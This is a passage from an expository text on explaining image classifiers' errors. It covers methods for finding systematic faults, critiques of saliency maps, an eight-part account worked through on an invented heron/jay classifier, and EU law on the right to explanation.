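A single error may be a fluke, so the last check is to look for others like it. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines a fault as systematic if, among pictures with the same correct label, the error rate is much higher for those with a certain feature than for those without it. The comparison has to include pictures the classifier got right. For example, all four misclassified jays are blue, but so are the 47 classified correctly, so blue plumage does not indicate a systematic fault.

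When nobody knows which feature to count, software can search for groups of similar errors. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, do this for concept bottleneck models, whose labels depend only on scores for named concepts. CB-SLICE works in three steps:

1. It overwrites one concept score at a time and selects the concepts that change the label probabilities most.
2. It sorts the misclassified pictures into groups with similar scores for those concepts.
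3. It describes each group by the concepts that do most to determine which pictures belong to it.

On Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues checked the ten most typical pictures in the groups that best matched the known faults. Between 78% and 83% of these pictures belonged there, depending on how they trained the model, compared with 62% to 72% for Domino, an earlier method.

One group consisted of landbirds labelled "waterbird". The water behind them can't by itself explain these errors, because the model labelled about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. The model had also wrongly scored these birds' size as medium. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, and the figure was close to 100% for those with a lake behind them. The invented classifier is simpler, because it mislabels every jay beside a marsh.

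In other groups, the model scored all the listed concepts correctly and still gave the wrong label. This usually happened with combinations of concepts that were rare in training, such as blond men without a big nose in a collection of celebrity photographs. The remedy is to add more pictures of the rare combination. When the model scores a concept incorrectly, the remedy is instead to improve its recognition of that concept.

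CB-SLICE needs a concept bottleneck model and a good list of concepts. Someone with an ordinary classifier would have to train such a model as a substitute, and its errors might have different causes from the original's. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that existing tests of these methods mainly use simplified shortcuts such as those in Waterbirds, so it is less clear how well the methods find faults that nobody planted or expected.

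### What a map of an error can hide

A heat map for a wrong label can seem to explain the error even when the map would look the same for any label. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a husky. They look essentially the same, although one is supposed to mark the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". Rudin criticises showing only the map for the correct label, because the maps could be identical even if the network were always wrong. To explain a confident error, it therefore helps to make maps for both the wrong label and the right one. If the two match, neither explains why the network chose one label over the other.

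Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, measured how well people could tell saliency maps apart. Participants saw an animal photograph with maps for four possible labels and had to pick the map for the correct label. They succeeded 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM and 22.2% with Integrated Gradients, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

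Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, explain two errors with a different kind of picture. For each photograph, they train a small network to find a mask that hides as much as possible while preserving the classifier's label and internal activity. One classifier labelled a wooden toilet seat "paintbrush", and the mask kept almost nothing but the decorative print on the seat. For a photograph of a stinkhorn mushroom labelled "goldfish", the mask kept the mushroom and parts of the background.

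The print is a plausible cause of the "paintbrush" label, but the mask shows only that the print was enough to reproduce the label. Covering the print and running the classifier again would show whether the label depended on it. Suhail and colleagues conclude that the model made little use of the mushroom, which is hard to reconcile with a mask that includes it. They don't discuss the confidence of either label, so these may not have been confident errors.

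Masking can also make an error look more confident than it was if readers see only the masked picture. In another of their examples, a network labelled a charger "radio" with a confidence of 0.28, and masking the picture raised this to 0.91. An increase is not surprising, because the method rewards masks that give the label a high probability.

### When readers find an error justified

In a second experiment, Samuel and colleagues counted it in a method's favour if such pictures were persuasive. Participants saw misclassified animal photographs, each with two maps, one for the correct label and one for the network's label. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the explanations were justified for the misclassified image. The researchers called the average rating the method's reliability. Gradient SHAP scored highest at 3.38 and Integrated Gradients lowest at 3.11. All nine methods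 were close to the neutral 3, and individual ratings varied by more than a point, so the ranking means little.

The larger problem is that the researchers never compared the ratings with what the network had relied on. For the marsh jay, readers might well prefer a map that marks the bird's blue-grey back over the faithful map, which marks the marsh. A method that produced excuses for every error would do very well in this experiment. A high rating can also mean that the map helped the reader see what caused the error, but the rating scale doesn't distinguish such maps from excuses.

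*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) uses a somewhat better test, in which participants see only the explanation and guess which label the model gave. The guess has a right answer, and the method scores points when participants find it, even if the model's label was wrong. But an explanation that cited a long neck the marsh jay doesn't have would lead everyone to guess "heron" and would still get full marks. To catch such an explanation, a tester needs errors with a known cause, such as a planted shortcut, and should ask participants to name the cause.

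Olmo and colleagues propose changing the errors themselves. The usual cross-entropy loss is the same whether a network mistakes a heron for an egret or for a bottle. Their weighted loss takes account of how reasonable each mistake would seem to a person:

loss = -sum over all labels j of (weight of label j, given the correct label) × ln(probability of label j)

Suppose the correct label is "heron", and the weights are 0.7 for "heron", 0.2 for "egret" and 0.1 for "bottle". A network that gives these labels probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has a loss of 1.43. Swapping the probabilities of "egret" and "bottle" raises the loss to 1.62. The ordinary loss is 1.61 in both cases.

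The weights can come from people's ratings or from WordNet, a database of how word meanings are related. On ImageNet, training with WordNet weights lowered accuracy from 79.68% to 78.74%. It also raised the average rating people gave the errors from 1.456 to 2.897, on a five-step scale from "highly unreasonable" to "highly reasonable". People rated only 50 errors, chosen from pictures that both networks had labelled with something far from the correct category, so the improvement applies to the worst mistakes rather than to all of them.

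This is more honest than making a bad error sound reasonable, because it changes the label rather than the explanation. It may also prevent offensive errors, such as labelling a person as an animal. But people are less likely to notice a plausible error. Olmo and colleagues also note that the least surprising mistake isn't always the least harmful. A self-driving car will still stop if it mistakes a kangaroo for a boy, but it may not if it mistakes the kangaroo for a bottle.

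A sensible-looking error can also have a bad cause. Mistaking a jay for a heron is already understandable, since both are birds and both can look blue, so this kind of training would do little to stop the classifier from relying on the marsh.

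## What a complete account of one judgement contains

After these checks, someone explaining the marsh jay judgement must still turn a score, a heat map, several edited photographs and a list of training pictures into an account that a reader can use and check. A complete account has eight parts, and leaving out any of them makes a particular mistake more likely.

### The eight parts

The account opens with the question of why the classifier chose "heron" rather than "jay". Without this contrast, it might list the blue plumage alongside the marsh as a reason for the label, when the plumage explains only the higher confidence.

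The account then gives the label, a calibrated estimate of its uncertainty, and a note of which pictures the estimate comes from. The estimate lets readers distinguish a label given at 0.51 from one given at 0.95. Readers also need the note so that they don't apply the estimate to pictures it doesn't fit. None of the 99 photographs used to tune the classifier shows a heron on sand, so the 96% accuracy on those photographs comes entirely from other kinds of picture.

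So far the jay and the heron on sand would have the same account. They differ in which part of the image produced the label and in what the classifier recognised that part as. A complete account needs both, because the region alone can mislead. Suppose a developer learns that the lower half of the photograph determined the label, blames the reeds, and adds 200 training pictures of jays among reeds. If the network had responded to open water instead, it would still label the next jay on a lake shore "heron".

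Even naming a region correctly does not show what would have changed the label. If the marsh and the heron's neck have equal Shapley scores, a reader could easily suppose that removing the marsh would change the label to "jay". An edited picture without the marsh, which the classifier still labels "heron", shows that it would not.

The account should also explain why the network learned the rule. Otherwise the developer may correct this one label by hand and consider the problem solved, while the classifier continues to mislabel other jays beside marshes.

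All these statements can be true of a label that nobody should accept, so the account also has to state whether the rule is a good reason for this label, given everything visible in the picture. No explanation method can determine that, because it depends on what herons look like and where they live. If the account leaves it out, the marsh and the long neck look like equally good reasons for the label.

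The last part lists the tests the explanation has passed and the known limits of those tests. Without this list, a reader could not tell a true explanation from a fluent but false one, such as one that cites a long neck the jay doesn't have.

### Two accounts of the same report

Here is the whole account for the jay beside the marsh:

1. Question: why did the classifier output "heron" and not "jay"?
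2. Label and uncertainty: "heron" at 0.95, or 0.96 after temperature scaling. The classifier was right about 95 of the 99 tuning photographs but wrong about all four jays beside marshes, so the overall figure is far too high for this picture.
3. Part of the image: the background. It yields "heron" at 0.88 even when everything else is masked.
4. Recognised as: a wetland. The invented classifier has a cue for this, but for a real network the name would be one of the least certain parts of the account.
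5. What would have changed the label: replacing the marsh with woodland gives "jay" at 0.95. Removing the blue plumage does not change the label.
6. Why the classifier learned the rule: probably because nearly all the herons in its training pictures stood in marshes and nearly all the jays sat in woods.
7. Whether the rule is a good reason: no. A marsh would be fair evidence if the bird were hidden, but this bird's short neck is in plain view.
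8. Tests and limits: replacing an equally large area that contains no marsh leaves the label alone, so the editing itself did not cause the change. The sixth part is an inference from the training pictures, because nobody has retrained the classifier with the backgrounds swapped.

The limits would be wider for a network whose formula nobody can read. A network that mislabelled only half of all marsh jays would still get four in a row wrong one time in 16, so four errors on four marsh jays would not be conclusive.

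The explanation for the photograph's owner could be much shorter: "The software called your jay a heron because of the marsh behind it. With a wood behind it, the software calls the same bird a jay. The background is a poor reason for a label when the bird is visible, so you can ignore the label."

The classifier also labels the heron on dry sand "heron" at 0.95, but this judgement needs a different account. The classifier output "heron" and not "jay" because of the long neck. Removing the neck gives "jay" at 0.95, and the sand did not affect the output. A long neck is a good reason to call a bird a heron, and the label is right. The classifier probably learned this cue from the few training herons that stood away from water, since the marsh would have predicted the label equally well for the others.

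So the user should reject the label on the jay and keep the one on the heron. The account of the jay also suggests sending an expert every picture that shows a marsh but no long neck, which is a better rule than sending those with low confidence. Among the 99 photographs, it would select all four errors and no correctly labelled pictures, though in other photographs it would also select a heron that had tucked in its neck.

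The account of the heron does not reveal the marsh shortcut, because there is no marsh in the picture. A good account of one label does not show that the classifier is reliable in general, and someone who read only this one would overrate the classifier.

### Fitting the account to its reader

Few readers need all eight parts at the same length. Suppose a hospital's classifier reports a collapsed lung because it detected a chest drain, the shortcut that Kina and Petersen studied. The developer, the doctor and the patient must each make a different decision.

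| Reader | Decision | What to put first | What can stay in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether and how to change the classifier | Why it learned the rule, how many other X-rays share the fault, and the tests with their limits | Very little |
| Doctor | Whether to act on this finding | Error rate for patients with a drain, the region that decided the label, and the output with the drain covered | Training examples and internal features |
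| Patient | Whether to accept or contest what follows from it | What the software relied on, what would have changed the result, and whether that was a good reason | Calibration method and details of the tests |

The doctor's version could be two lines long: "The software reported a collapsed lung because of the drain. With the drain covered, it no longer does." The doctor would then know to examine the lung without relying on the label. A heat map without this statement would take longer to read and might be misread.

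Some anecdotal evidence supports keeping the account short. On Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, a contributor who signs as Jessica reported on a talk about the limits of explanation. One reader, whose thesis dealt with acute care clinicians, replied that they had yet to meet a clinician who found SHAP values useful under time pressure, and that such tools usually fall out of use within a month or two.

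The versions may differ in length and wording, but they must all name the same cause. Doctors expect the evidence for a collapsed lung to be in the lung. A version that pointed to the lung because doctors would find that more convincing would be plausible but unfaithful.

### What European law requires

A person affected by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), which concerned credit scoring, not images. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested very good credit,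 which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

The case turned on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose is to let them give their view of the decision and contest it. Several points in the ruling bear on the parts of an account:

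- Handing over a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining.
- The national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.
- If the company pleads trade secrets or other people's privacy, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

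The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, and the point about changed data describes a counterfactual. The ruling is less demanding about tests. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had proposed giving the customer the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The judges did not make these disclosures a minimum requirement, or require the company to explain how its system came to use its rule. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how it used them.

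The GDPR right applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing of personal data and has legal or similarly significant effects. Suppose a university's software automatically rejects an applicant after misreading a handwritten 4 as a 9 on a scanned exam paper. Following the ruling, the university could explain that the software read the digit as a 9 because its top was nearly closed, and that it reads the same digit as a 4 when the top is open. The applicant could then point to the paper and contest the result.

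If an admissions officer made the decision on the basis of the software's output, the EU's AI Act might apply instead. Article 86 of the Act lets the affected person ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, apart from one category. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

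Annex III includes education, employment and access to essential services. Medical devices generally fall under Annex I, according to a summary by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL (2026), and Article 86 does not cover that list. The patient with the chest drain may have neither right, because a doctor makes the final decision and the classifier is probably a medical device.

As of December 2026, it is unclear whether anyone can already use Article 86 of the AI Act. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, the date that an Austrian consumer manual from the Sozialministerium (2025) gave for Article 86. In July 2026, however, the EU amended the Act, and the amending text on EUR-Lex postpones the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It doesn't postpone Article 86 by name, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation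 Timeline* (2026) confirms that the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk.

Under the amended text, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before those dates only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The required content of an explanation under Article 86 is also unsettled. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, proposes reading Article 86 in light of the ruling on credit scoring, so that an explanation would have to tell people enough to recognise a possible violation and complain about it. It also proposes that organisations explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A more sceptical argument, published by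 the research project AlgoSoc, is that Article 86 may have little practical effect because it remains secondary to the GDPR right.

### People cannot say why they see a "2"

Some critics doubt that anyone should expect explanations from a classifier, because people explain themselves poorly. Jessica's *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn’t excuse* discusses a version of this argument that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put forward in 2018. The argument is that people can't say exactly how they recognise a handwritten 2, yet we trust them anyway, so we shouldn't ask more of a network. The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon had made the point about recognition decades earlier.

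Jessica quotes a reply from her fellow blogger Keith, who argues that people can study what a prediction model implies in a way that they can't study a mind, because the model is an abstraction that people built. This is clearly true of the heron-and-jay classifier, whose formula fits on one line. Keith concedes that abstractions can become too complex to follow, and a large network is complex. But even a large network is easier to test than a person in one respect, because a tester can show it the same photograph with and without the marsh, and the first showing won't affect its response to the second.

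In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues for a moderate standard by comparing classifiers with human experts. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen holds that scientists can't responsibly rely on a classifier unless someone can explain the basis of its classifications on request. Peters replies that human experts would fail a strict version of this test, because irrelevant features can influence them without their knowing it. In his example, a neuroradiologist diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan and supports the diagnosis by citing the plaques in one region, her training on thousands of scans, and her record of accuracy. We would normally accept these as good reasons, although nobody can inspect her mind.

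A similar defence of the label "heron" would cite the marsh, the thousands of bird photographs in training, and the classifier's 96% accuracy. It fails because the reader can see that a marsh is a poor reason for the label when the bird is visible. If it cited a long neck in a blurred photograph instead, the reader might accept it. Such a defence therefore works only if the features it cites are the ones that affected the judgement. We usually have to take the neuroradiologist's word for that, but we can test which features affected the classifier's label.

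The comparison justifies giving up a complete trace of the network's calculation and absolute certainty about what it recognised. The account should still include the edited pictures, the calibrated uncertainty and the judgement about reasons, because none of them requires looking inside the network.

### Reliability in place of explanation

Another objection is that a well-tested classifier needs no explanation. The ethicist Alex John London has defended a version of this view for medicine, as have Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma. A reader of Jessica's blog mentions a related proposal to test black boxes for safety and effectiveness in randomised clinical trials instead of trying to explain them.

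This view is persuasive when the question is whether to use a classifier. A hospital deciding between two systems would learn more from a trial on its own patients than from heat maps. Large tests are also better than explanations at revealing that something is wrong. Zech and colleagues found that their pneumonia network did worse on X-rays from a new hospital. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations rarely exposed a shortcut that nobody suspected.

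But a reliability figure applies to a group of pictures, and someone has to choose the group. The 96% for the tuning photographs can't be used to predict how reliable the classifier is on the marsh jays. If more jays moved into the marshes, repeated testing would reveal the fall in accuracy, but someone would still have to find out what the wrong labels had in common. A reliability figure also doesn't help the rejected applicant who needs to know whether the software misread their exam paper.

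Peters holds that reliability is only one of the conditions for trusting a developer, as he explained in reply to Koskinen, who had read him as saying it was enough. He also requires expert validation, collaboration with scientists in the field, continued monitoring, and explanations that are "sufficiently faithful" for the purpose. How faithful they must be depends on what is at stake.

Peters recommends checking faithfulness with a combination of tests, such as masking the highlighted features, creating counterfactuals and comparing the results of different methods. The first two give much stronger evidence than the third, because methods can agree when they share a flaw. Several map methods, for example, multiply the gradient by the picture. He also suggests comparing explanations across models trained on the same data. Differences between models need not count against an explanation,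 since two networks can give the same label for different reasons.

The label with its uncertainty and the list of tests are enough if the goal is tested reliability. Anyone who has to repair the classifier, contest one label, or decide whether a past test applies to a new kind of picture also needs the other parts.

### Evidence about the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan holds that we usually lack evidence linking the model to its subject, not knowledge of the model's inner workings. In the bird example, that evidence would show whether marshes indicate herons, and whether they still do when the bird has a short neck. Someone could know every weight in the classifier and still be unable to answer those questions.

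This objection strengthens the part of the account about whether the rule is a good reason. The suppressor example does too, because only facts about light and birds could show that the sky's brightness had no connection with either species.

However, a birdwatcher has to know which link to investigate. Evidence about herons' necks, for example, is irrelevant to the label on the marsh jay. Finding the right link requires the region, a name for it and an edited picture, but not a trace of the network's internal units. Only a developer who wants to delete the shortcut from the network needs that trace.

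### What a short explanation leaves out

The talk Jessica reported was by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg, who argued that guarantees for explanations hold mainly where nobody needs them. She used n-Shapley values, an extension of Shapley values that also scores combinations of up to n features. If n is at least the size of the largest group of interacting features, they represent the model exactly.

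For the heron-and-jay classifier, pairs are enough, because max(W, L) equals W + L - W × L when the cues are 0 or 1:

m = -4 + 6W + 6L - 6(W × L) + B

For the heron in a marsh, the extended scores are 6 for the marsh, 6 for the neck, -6 for the two together and 1 for the plumage. The -6 means that once either the marsh or the neck is present, the other adds nothing. The ordinary scores split the -6 equally between the marsh and the neck, leaving 3 each, and so no longer show the interaction.

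Fifty regions would produce 50 scores for single regions, 1,225 for pairs, and about 1.1 quadrillion for all possible combinations. Nobody could read the complete list, and a short list averages over whatever it omits.

The best reply to the objection is that an account of one label doesn't have to reproduce the model. The statement "With the marsh removed, the output is 'jay'" leaves out nearly everything about the classifier, but it is exactly true and takes one run to check. The objection is strongest against region scores and names for what the network recognised, because readers tend to generalise from them. It doesn't rule out using an edited picture, as long as the account includes the caveat that other edits might also have changed the label.

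Peters adds, citing Sullivan, that science often benefits from idealisations such as frictionless planes. Leaving the plumage out of the explanation for "heron" is a harmless simplification of this kind, but adding a long neck would give the reader a false cause.

A simpler model can sometimes avoid the difficulty. Keith notes that simple models often predict as accurately as complex ones, particularly on tabular data. A reader of the blog describes a plain statistical model that matched more complex ones at predicting fires in electrical equipment. Keith accepts that simple models have not caught up in some applications.

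Von Luxburg also warns about organisations that would rather not explain their decisions. A lender has little reason to reveal why it refused a loan, because applicants could then change just enough to qualify. Different methods give different explanations of the same output, so the lender can choose one that is defensible by some standard but hides the real reason. Jessica reports the conclusion that laws guaranteeing a right to explanation overlook this.

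The Austrian customer's experience suggests the worry is realistic. But the ruling lets a court examine material that a company wants to keep secret, and a court could use that power to have the model tested. Edited inputs suit such a test well, as long as the company doesn't choose them. If the rejected applicant or an independent expert can pick the edits and see the new outputs, a false explanation is much harder to maintain.
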